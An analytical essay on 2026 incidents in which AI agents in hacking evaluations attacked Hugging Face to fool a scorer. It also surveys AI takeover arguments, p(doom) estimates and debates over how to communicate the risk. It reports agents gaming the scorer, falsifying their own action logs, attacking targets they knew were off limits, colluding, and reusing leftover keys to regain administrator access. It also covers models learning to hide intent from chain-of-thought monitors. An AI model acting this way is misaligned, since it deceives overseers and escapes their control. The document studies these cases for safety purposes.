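Early reports described the agents as stealing answers, possibly without knowing that they were doing anything wrong. Forlini wrote in July that the agents might not have considered the work cheating. The transcripts changed both parts of that account.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned them full marks, because OpenAI did not check how they had obtained it. But the agents had read a research paper on ExploitGym that led them to expect such a check, so they spent the next several days trying to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked.

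Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' past attempts | 89 |
| Getting credentials or computing infrastructure for general use | 66 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

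The agents also recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another declined to take part because the activity was malicious, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. They often reasoned that the task was impossible and the others were already doing it. No agent tried to alert a person, and a search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered it.

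This counts as power-seeking on a small scale, since the agents acquired access and credentials as a means to something else. The 66 agents that wanted them for general use are the best real-world example so far of instrumental convergence. But instrumental convergence also predicts that agents will try to keep running, whereas these agents repeatedly risked or ended their own runs in experiments that could help only the others. Many had little left to lose, but one agreed to stop with most of its allowance unused after others pressed it to.

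Training explains the agents' behavior more simply than any general theory does, because they were repeating on a large scale what had earned rewards before. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents. When OpenAI reviewed the training records, it found tasks in which the model had cheated, received the reward and then cheated more often. The model had also earned rewards by communicating through improvised channels.

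The attempts to falsify records are harder to dismiss. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the logs of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain false entries, where the log shows one command and the computer ran another. All the false entries that investigators found were small, obvious trials. The agents meant to deceive the automated scorer. Signs that they were trying to mislead people were rare and weak, such as harmless-sounding labels on malicious files, but a human reviewer would read the same logs.

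### How good was the check?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 full transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. This is much better access than outsiders normally get, and they are unusually frank about its limits. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

The greatest limitation is that most transcripts were far too long for the investigators to read themselves. They had AI agents search and summarise them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

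OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates, had the right to remove non-public information, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. They write that, apart from the removals they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had locked it away. Their agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked, or whether the agents would have done something worse. They also acknowledge that they made some judgement calls partly to keep companies willing to invite investigators.

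These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The message count comes from a stored record of the message board, and the investigators traced a sample of the messages to the agents that wrote them. The table of reasons is less reliable, because an AI model sorted the reasons and nobody had time to check the sorting closely. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions than Wijk and colleagues do, but both agree that the agents were trying to pass a test without doing it properly, and the agents' own words support that.

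### Anthropic, Meta and one contractor

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

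The answer to the first question is different here. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic had given the models a fictional scenario and told them the flag was on another machine. The test network was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the tests. A model that got into a real company's computers may have taken them for part of the scenario. That is a serious failure of containment, but weaker evidence of misalignment than the July transcripts, in which agents wrote that their target was out of bounds. Anthropic had switched off its usual filters and monitoring, though the models kept their safety training.

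In August, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had got onto the internet during a test by the same contractor, Irregular, and exploited a weakness in another company's service. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular said this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported, and it denied that the model had escaped from anything.

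It would be fair to report that models from three leading companies had hacked outsiders within weeks. But the Anthropic and Meta cases involved the same contractor and the same kind of mistake, so they are not two independent signs of the same tendency. A case at Britain's AI Security Institute adds more to the evidence, because the testers had connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose and it still took a series of unauthorised actions, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

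A rate calculated from such numbers, for example three incidents in 141,000 runs, would mislead in both directions. Anthropic selected these tests because they involve hacking, so they reveal little about ordinary use. And if most of the runs had no way out, the low rate partly reflects how rarely escape was possible.

### Means, motive and opportunity

In May, two months before the attack, METR published a useful way to sort this kind of evidence. Its Frontier Risk Report examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as of February and March. Like a detective, it considered means (what harmful things agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt would succeed against the safeguards in place). Harm requires all three, so removing any one would prevent it.

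| | What the July attack adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Agents found unknown security flaws and kept up joint projects for days | Whether they could survive a determined effort to remove them |
| Motive | They broke clear limits for the sake of a score | Whether they would do so for lasting independence |
| Opportunity | Isolation failed, and OpenAI took over a week to notice | How they would fare with all the usual safeguards on |

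The July incident falls just short of the rogue deployment that was METR's main concern. OpenAI had started the agents itself and knew that they were running, though not what they were doing, and much of the attack stopped when their runs ended. Something closer to a lasting rogue deployment happened on 19 July, when agents on a different unreleased model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access inside OpenAI's research systems. Nobody had planned for the later agents to take over from the earlier ones, but the leftover access had much the same effect. OpenAI's staff removed the accounts and closed the known routes within about a day of the alert.

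METR had predicted that rogue deployments would become substantially harder to remove in the months after its assessment, and the July events fit that prediction. But METR's evidence is limited because companies could withdraw from the exercise without any announcement, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central. According to The Decoder, the report also lists 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The list shows that the problem is not confined to one company, but nobody can tell how common it is without knowing how many runs produced those incidents.

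### When the written reasoning stops being reliable

Nearly everything outsiders know about motive in these cases comes from the chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself as it works through a task. The July agents openly discussed cheating, forbidden targets and falsified logs in theirs, even though they were careful about what the scorer might see. Wijk and colleagues suspect the agents were this open because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what models write in the chain of thought.

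Training can remove that openness. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a monitor that read a model's chain of thought was much better at catching cheating than one that saw only its actions. But when they penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to hide its intent and went on cheating. Google reported an accidental version of this in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what its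 models write in their reasoning.

Google's document also reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. By the four questions, this result is welcome but has two weaknesses. Google checked its own model, and the model may be able to recognise a test built to tempt it. The accident in training is more informative, because another developer could make the same mistake without noticing. A company that did so would see fewer alarming transcripts and might conclude that its models had improved.

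### Halfway to takeover, or one bad kind of agent?

Ajeya Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* gives the most alarming reading by someone who saw the transcripts. Writing for herself, not METR, she compares the attack with the cheating that was typical six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test to make it pass. Against that background, she writes, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

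Cotra's line describes how far agents had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. It gives no probability or date, though people have quoted it as a forecast. She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden rogue deployment going inside an AI company, and she expects that within six months leading agents will be *capable* of setting one up. The rest of her route to takeover is longer. The hidden agents would have to get newer models to join them, disable the monitoring and gain control of the company's research, while governments and armies came to depend on the company's systems.

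Her best point is that agents trying to conceal what they did might leave much less evidence, and that a company might keep quiet about what it found. The July agents were trying to fool a scorer and made little effort to hide from people. She said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* episode that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

"Halfway" is hard to defend as a measurement, though. To get from stolen credentials to control of a company, and then of armies, AI agents would have to overcome people who are actively resisting, and the July agents stopped when Hugging Face shut them out. Each stage could be much harder than the one before it, so most of the distance could still lie ahead even if everything Cotra reports about the agents is true.

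The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the summer's attacks. He thinks the hazard is limited to agents with four properties: the agent has hacking tools, its language model has lost its guardrails, few checks limit what it may do, and it runs for days without supervision under orders never to give up. Millions of programmers use ordinary agents without such trouble. He argues that the companies could immediately stop building the dangerous kind and lose almost no revenue. He also doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, since their abilities are more uneven than the companies suggest in their announcements.

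OpenAI's hundredfold figure supports him, and so does its scan of tens of millions of coding-agent records, which he says found no high-severity incidents. Anyone who tells a general audience that the chatbots on their phones might do what the July agents did should expect this objection, and the objection would be correct.

However, the class of agents is broader than it looks. OpenAI traces the first notes between agents to May, during training on tasks unrelated to hacking. One agent that could not open the links in a spreadsheet exercise tried to break through the download service to reach them. Another, which needed a missing file for a protein task, left a note asking other agents to upload it. So agents without Newport's first property had already begun to behave this way, although hacking tasks gave them far more scope to do damage. Two of his other properties, long unsupervised work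 and persistence, are much of what companies hope to sell. Developers can keep the filters on and review every risky action, but they are unlikely to give up agents that carry on when a task gets difficult.

Newport's remedy would still help whether or not he is right about superintelligence, and Cotra could accept nearly all of it. They disagree mostly about whether dangerous agents will remain a special laboratory set-up or ordinary agents will come to resemble them.

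### What the evidence does to the six premises

The cases matter most for the alignment-difficulty premise of Carlsmith's argument, because that premise concerns agents that merely look safe enough to use. GPT-5.6 Sol was good enough to sell, and its behaviour with customers had not revealed that copies of it would join the attack once some protections were off and other agents were already involved. But OpenAI's figures suggest that fairly ordinary measures greatly reduce this behaviour, so making a tolerably safe agent may be less difficult than knowing what it will do in untested conditions.

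The weaker half of the power-seeking premise, that AI agents will gather unauthorised access, now has real support. Sceptics can no longer say, as they could before 2026, that this happens only in theory or in stories researchers wrote for the agents. But the premise also requires enormous harm, which Carlsmith puts at more than $1 trillion, and nothing in these cases comes near that. The agents were working towards a test score, and there is no sign that they had plans beyond it.

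The evidence on incentives is mixed. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, which is the kind of haste the argument predicts. But in late July it stopped all work on the research model and models derived from it, which suggests that companies will give up a valuable model once the damage is public.

The case for the disempowerment premise has hardly changed, because people found the intruders, locked them out and switched off the models. But one assumption behind the scenario of many systems acting together now has more support. Karnofsky assumed that copies of a model would cooperate, and there had been little evidence that they would. In July, hundreds did so without any person telling them to, often to the detriment of their own tasks. That also gives us less reason to hope that copies of a model will reliably report one another.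 The case for the catastrophe premise is unchanged because that premise is about values.

Someone who thought takeover unlikely because machines have no drive to gain power should therefore revise that view more than someone who thought people would stop them in time. We cannot use the July attack to decide between Cotra and Newport, because both would expect persistent agents to cheat when given impossible tasks and weak supervision. Three kinds of finding would help more: agents that do similar things with every normal safeguard on, agents that try to deceive people rather than an automatic scorer, and agents that keep the access they gained for a task after it ends.

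## Putting a probability on the whole case

The evidence from 2026 is a reason to raise some of the probabilities in the takeover argument more than others. To see what that does to the total, a reader needs a figure for each premise, and Carlsmith published his in April 2021. Each is his estimate of the chance that a premise will be true by 2070 if all the earlier ones are. Multiplying them gives

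0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. In May 2022 he raised the total to above 10%, but he did not give new figures for the six premises.

### Changing one premise at a time

| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Total if this premise were certain | Total if it had only a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
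| Incentives | 80% | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 12.8% | 1.3% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% | 1.3% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 0.5% |

Halving any one figure halves the total, so a sceptic can lower the estimate a long way by disputing a single premise. Raising it is harder, because even setting alignment difficulty or disempowerment, the two figures with the most room to rise, to 100% brings the total only to about 13%.

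The premises about feasibility and incentives look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021, because companies already sell agents that work for days and can outdo specialists at some valuable tasks. If both premises were certain and the rest stayed the same, the total probability would be 9.9%. Rapid progress alone therefore can't justify an estimate of 50%, which would also require alignment difficulty, power-seeking and disempowerment to average about 81%, even with the first two premises certain.

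Doubts about superintelligence don't necessarily lower the feasibility figure much either, because Carlsmith's argument does not depend on superintelligence. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), for example, argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that AI's recent proofs do not show that it can invent new theories or keep improving itself without people.

Carlsmith put little weight on the exact total. The lowest and highest figures he found plausible for each premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six premises. He also had general doubts, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

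### Whether long chains make the answer too low

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks Carlsmith's method is biased. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so they give each step something near 50%. Multiplying three such steps gives 12.5%, and multiplying six gives 1.6%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects it mostly reflects the number of steps.

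His own figures show the effect. For a three-step version of the argument, he gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he quickly put figures on all six premises, he got 69% for what was meant to be the same event.

The multiplication itself is correct. The error comes from judging each step as if the earlier ones had taught us nothing. Suppose governments are equally likely to turn out competent or incompetent at handling AI:

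| | Chance that agents do $1 trillion of damage | Chance that this then leads to disempowerment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent governments | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Incompetent governments | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Simple average | 60% | 40% | 33% |

The chance that both steps happen is 33%, which is 60% for the damage times 55% for the next step. Multiplying the two averages, 60% and 40%, gives 24%, which is too low because the damage, if it happens, is evidence that governments are incompetent, and this raises the chance of the next step from 40% to 55%.

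Carlsmith agreed that shared causes matter but replied that some predictions do need many things to go a certain way. His example was being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He also saw no obvious connection between how easy alignment is and either how soon powerful AI arrives or how well society responds.

Most of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates comes from the probabilities they chose, not the method. Their largest disagreement is about whether people could contain misaligned systems. On the three-step version, Carlsmith gave 65% for feasibility, 35% for alignment difficulty and 20% for misaligned systems going on to cause an existential catastrophe, which multiply to 4.6%. Replacing only his feasibility figure with Soares's would raise the total to 5.9%. Replacing only the figure for alignment difficulty would raise it to 12.4%,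 and replacing only the figure for catastrophe would raise it to 21.6%.

Soares expects few useful warnings, because an AI able to do $1 trillion of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and considered raising his disempowerment figure. Soares also thinks people would waste any warning they did get, as he believes they did with Covid-19. Carlsmith replied that the reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, is also instructive. Events in the summer of 2026 gave some support to both views, since OpenAI ignored early signs but stopped work on a valuable model once the damage was public.

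### Steps that a story leaves out

A story with few steps has the opposite fault. "AI becomes superintelligent, has the wrong goals and kills everyone" has three steps, which come to 51% if each has an 80% chance. But the last step also depends on the system's goals conflicting with human survival, the system escaping notice, no other AI stopping it, and its being able to keep running without people. Multiplying in a 70% chance for each of these would lower the total to 12%. Many of the holes that Grace found in the basic case are missing steps of this kind. Carlsmith likewise defends his six premises by arguing that a case with very few steps, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how much has to happen.

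Some people reply that the risk is "disjunctive", meaning that any one of many things could cause it, whereas a "conjunctive" risk needs several things to happen together. *ai doom is not only disjunctive*, an essay on GreaterWrong, suggests that both descriptions are partly right. A catastrophe from any particular AI project needs many steps and is fairly unlikely, but there will be many projects. If 20 projects each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 33%. If all 20 were bound to have the same outcome, perhaps because one alignment method either works for all of them or for none, the chance would still be 2%.

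It helps to estimate the risk twice, once with a few broad steps and once with many narrow ones. If the answers differ, the step responsible is usually easy to find. Carlsmith made both kinds of estimate, but he deliberately made the two sets of figures consistent, so their agreement is weak confirmation. It also helps, before judging each step, to describe the world in which the earlier steps have come true, including what governments and companies must have done or failed to do.

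Soares's best suggestion is to write out survival as a chain of conditions too. In his illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Chances of 50%, 75% and 60% would give only a 22.5% chance of survival. Either chain can leave out routes to its outcome. People might survive without meeting all three conditions, as Carlsmith objected, and a catastrophe could happen without all six of his premises being true. If the totals from the two chains don't add up to 100%, the person who wrote them has either left out some routes or misjudged a step.

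### What 2,778 researchers answered

Surveys avoid the chain by asking directly about the conclusion. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published the final version of the best-known one, for which 2,778 AI researchers answered questions in 2023. Respondents received one of three questions about extinction at random, and the preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives the results for each:

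| Event | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the total divided by the number of people. They differ because a minority gave very high answers. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.4%, close to the real result for the first question. A reader who doesn't know which researcher to trust has some reason to use the mean, because it is the answer they would get on average by believing a researcher picked at random. The median is safer if some people picked a large number because they had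 no idea. Reporting only one hides how much the researchers disagreed.

The wording also affected the answers. The second event is one way in which the first could happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median was twice as high. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, where college graduates gave answers nearly a million times apart depending on how researchers asked about AI risk.

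All participants also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better than people, assuming someone builds it. The median probability they gave "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. About 38% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

At least 95% of the researchers who took part answered some version of each type of extinction question, according to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey. Critics sometimes say that only a handful did. The high response rate on these questions does not rule out bias in who chose to take part.

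Being an expert in AI also doesn't make someone good at prediction. The respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved a long-standing mathematical problem, but in 2026 AI solved several such problems. They misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive, a question closer to their own field than how governments would behave in a crisis. Many may not have studied the argument much either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Asking only people who know those ideas well creates another bias, because people who find the argument unconvincing seldom spend years on it.

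### How much depends on who answers

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with training and a good record in predicting events such as elections and wars, estimated the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. Grace and colleagues report these medians:

| Group | Median |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% |
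| AI experts | 3% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the survey's 5%, because the tournament asked only about extinction, not disempowerment. But the tournament's groups all answered the same question, and the highest median was more than twelve times the lowest.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard this as the best exercise of its kind, but in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* they point out that members of the same group disagreed widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds. In a follow-up study that brought sceptics and worried experts together, many of the disagreements came from broader differences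 in worldview. More discussion of AI alone may therefore do little to bring the estimates together.

An audience can differ from the experts even more. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked 89 people at a Harvard book talk by Soares almost the same question as the first one in the 2023 survey (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median answer was 40–60% before the talk and 60–80% after it. The respondents had chosen to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". That assumption rules out government intervention, which is one of the main reasons for a lower estimate.

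The 2023 survey can't show what researchers think after the events of 2026. A new survey would partly fix that, but its results might differ only because different people replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a better design, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same experts repeatedly, so we can see who changes their mind when new evidence arrives.

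### Named estimates of different things

News reports often list well-known people's p(doom) figures side by side. Most of those below come from two Axios articles from September 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all* and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Yoshua Bengio's estimate and the wording of Amodei's range come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

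| Person | Estimate | Event | Time span | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, a head of alignment research at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years | September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | None in the reports | In reports of September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None in the reports | 2025 or earlier |
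| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", without a definition | None in the reports | In reports of September 2026 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "Doom", without a definition | None in the reports | In reports of September 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | No figure; much less likely than a nuclear holocaust | "Doom", without a definition | None in the reports | In reports of September 2026 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None in the reports | 2023 |
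| Joseph Carlsmith | Above 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | May 2022 |

Amodei's estimate covers a much broader event than Hubinger's. It could include a terrorist attack with AI-designed germs, or a war that ruined civilisation but left survivors, and neither would require an AI to go rogue. Someone could therefore accept both figures without contradiction. We can't get a probability from LeCun's comparison without knowing how likely he thinks nuclear war is.

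The time span matters as much as the event. Suppose Hubinger's and Carlsmith's figures are both exactly 10% and the risk is the same every year. Hubinger's 10% in ten years then becomes about 37% by 2070, while Carlsmith's 10% over 48 years is only about 2% per decade. The yearly risk would not be constant, but two people who both say "over 10%" may still disagree about the risk per decade by a factor of nearly five.

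Hinton, who has given one of these figures himself, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore these estimates, because nobody can justify them to someone who disagrees. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to AI causing human extinction. Physicists can estimate the risk from very large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI, even after the incidents of 2026, because nobody knows how many break-ins to expect for every attempt at lasting control, or whether the ratio will hold for more capable systems.

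That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster's record on elections doesn't help much, because ordinary scoring hardly penalises people for overestimating very rare events. They imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that he never gives a probability below 1%. Depending on the scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million or a trillion forecasts to show reliably that he was worse than a perfect forecaster.

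They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and because a high p(doom) can be a sign of loyalty among people who work on AI safety. They think a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, should give the public a better reason than a survey average.

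These are strong objections to treating 5% or 10% as a measurement, but weaker reasons to do without probabilities, because choosing not to act also depends on a view of the risk. Carlsmith observes that our actions often express bets about the future even when we make no explicit forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a bet when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay pointed out that if the uncertainty is as great as they say, they can't be confident in that claim either. They also used a rough number of their own when Lina Khan, then head of the American consumer protection agency, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They replied that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism.

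They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible ones. But to find such policies, someone has to work out how low the risk could be before each one stopped being worthwhile. They then only need to judge whether the risk is above or below that level, not estimate it precisely.

### When a precaution stops being worthwhile

Suppose a precaution costs C, removes a fraction r of the risk, and the catastrophe would cause a loss L. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the precaution is worthwhile if the probability of the catastrophe is above

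p = C / (r × L)

Suppose governments require independent monitoring of the most capable AI agents, which costs $100 billion over ten years and cuts the risk of human extinction from AI in that time by a tenth. A low estimate of the loss from extinction counts only the 8 billion people alive today and values each life at $1 million, for a total of $8,000 trillion. The threshold is then $100 billion divided by $800 trillion (a tenth of that loss), or 0.0125%. The monitoring is worth paying for if the chance of extinction from AI in those ten years is at least one in 8,000.

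The result depends on the assumptions, which are all invented for illustration except the $16 trillion loss. Carlsmith cites that figure as an estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Loss if the disaster happens | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, to prevent extinction | $100 billion | 10% | $8,000 trillion | 0.0125% |
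| The same monitoring, if it works a tenth as well | $100 billion | 1% | $8,000 trillion | 0.125% |
| Monitoring, to prevent a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 | $100 billion | 10% | $16 trillion | 6.25% |
| A ten-year halt to the most advanced AI development, to prevent extinction | $5 trillion | 20% | $8,000 trillion | 0.31% |

The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.05% per decade if spread evenly over the years to 2100. That is roughly four times the threshold for monitoring in the first row, so even this sceptical group's estimate would justify the monitoring programme. It would not justify the halt, but Hubinger's estimate would, at about thirty times the threshold. People who disagree enormously about the risk can therefore support the same cheap precaution, but they would still have to argue about the probability when a precaution is expensive.

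They also have to argue about r, the share of the risk that the precaution removes. If monitoring worked only a tenth as well, the superforecasters' estimate would no longer justify it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would make a catastrophe more likely, r is negative, and no probability of extinction would justify the halt.

The value of L also needs limits. For a takeover that left everyone alive, L depends on how much people value governing themselves. If they thought such a takeover half as bad as extinction, the threshold for monitoring would double to 0.025%. If L also included all the people who might ever be born, the threshold would be so close to zero that almost any precaution would seem justified, however weak the evidence that it worked. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is enough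 reason to believe in God. Counting only people alive today avoids this problem, and the threshold is still very low. On these assumptions, a government that refused to pay for the monitoring would have to believe either that the risk was below one in 8,000 or that monitoring would remove much less than a tenth of it.

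## Choosing how alarmed to sound

Someone who has settled on a probability still has to decide how to talk about it. A speaker can truthfully call a 10% chance of human extinction either unlikely or an emergency, and people who worry about a takeover have argued for years about which to stress. The blogger Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, noticed that moderates and MIRI both sincerely believe their own message and also think it is better publicity. The moderates expect caution to keep universities, companies and governments listening, while MIRI thinks the public is sick of cautious, market-tested language. Since each side's view of what persuades people favors the message it already believes, there is reason not to take either side's word for it.

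### Saying the worst plainly

Nate Soares argues for bluntness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), which he wrote for people who share his fears, especially those in policy. He says listeners pick up a speaker's attitude, so they take the idea that AI might kill everyone more seriously when the speaker presents it as a serious and widely shared concern than when the speaker sounds ashamed of it. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping people out was a much bigger worry, and that this could start in as little as three years.

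Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the real worry, which he says is compatible with good manners. A speaker can tell senators that they don't have to agree, offer to explain the reasons for the worry, and work with them on other issues in the meantime.

Soares's evidence is mostly the advance praise for his book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. But Soares also says that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. The praise shows that blunt language doesn't repel every serious reader, but it is weak evidence about the average listener.

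Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed in a comment on the essay that speakers shouldn't sound ashamed. But he objected to acting as if a belief were obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. Listeners then wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or takes them for idiots, and it becomes awkward for them to ask why anyone would think that. Shlegeris tries to signal that some of his claims, such as "AI is a huge deal", are easier to accept than others, such as "the AI might want to take our stuff".

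Another commenter found the same pressure in Soares's own examples. The sentences he recommends are mostly about what the speaker thinks, such as "I don't think humanity should be doing it", so people can disagree without starting a quarrel. In those he warns against, the speaker tends to tell listeners what "we can all agree" on or what they ought to care about.

Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find something obvious or condescend to people who don't. He wants speakers to say confidently that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, and that this is reckless. That claim is much easier to defend than the title of his book, and someone who puts the risk at 25% can make it with as much conviction as someone who puts it at 90%.

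### Staying measured

Amodei gives nearly the opposite advice in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He warns against "doomerism", which for him includes both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He says that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In his account, a backlash followed, and by 2025 politicians were thinking more about AI's opportunities than its risks, even though the danger was closer. He wants people who warn about AI to be sober and factual enough that their warnings hold up when opinion shifts, to admit that their fears may prove groundless, and to ask for the least burdensome rules that would work.

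The advice is sensible, but Amodei offers no evidence that tone caused the backlash. The politicians Soares quotes gave other reasons for opposing regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said it would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would protect established companies from new competitors. They could have made the same objections to a soberly worded proposal.

Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, accuses Amodei of caricaturing Yudkowsky and Soares without naming them, which makes it harder for readers to check the pair's arguments. This is partly fair. Amodei acknowledges that many people have thought soberly about the risks for years, but he associates the view that AI will inevitably seek power with doomerism. A person can reach a high estimate of the risk by ordinary reasoning. Bensinger also points out that Amodei calls pessimism self-fulfilling while being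 pessimistic himself about an agreement with China. If enough powerful people believe no agreement is possible, nobody will try to negotiate one.

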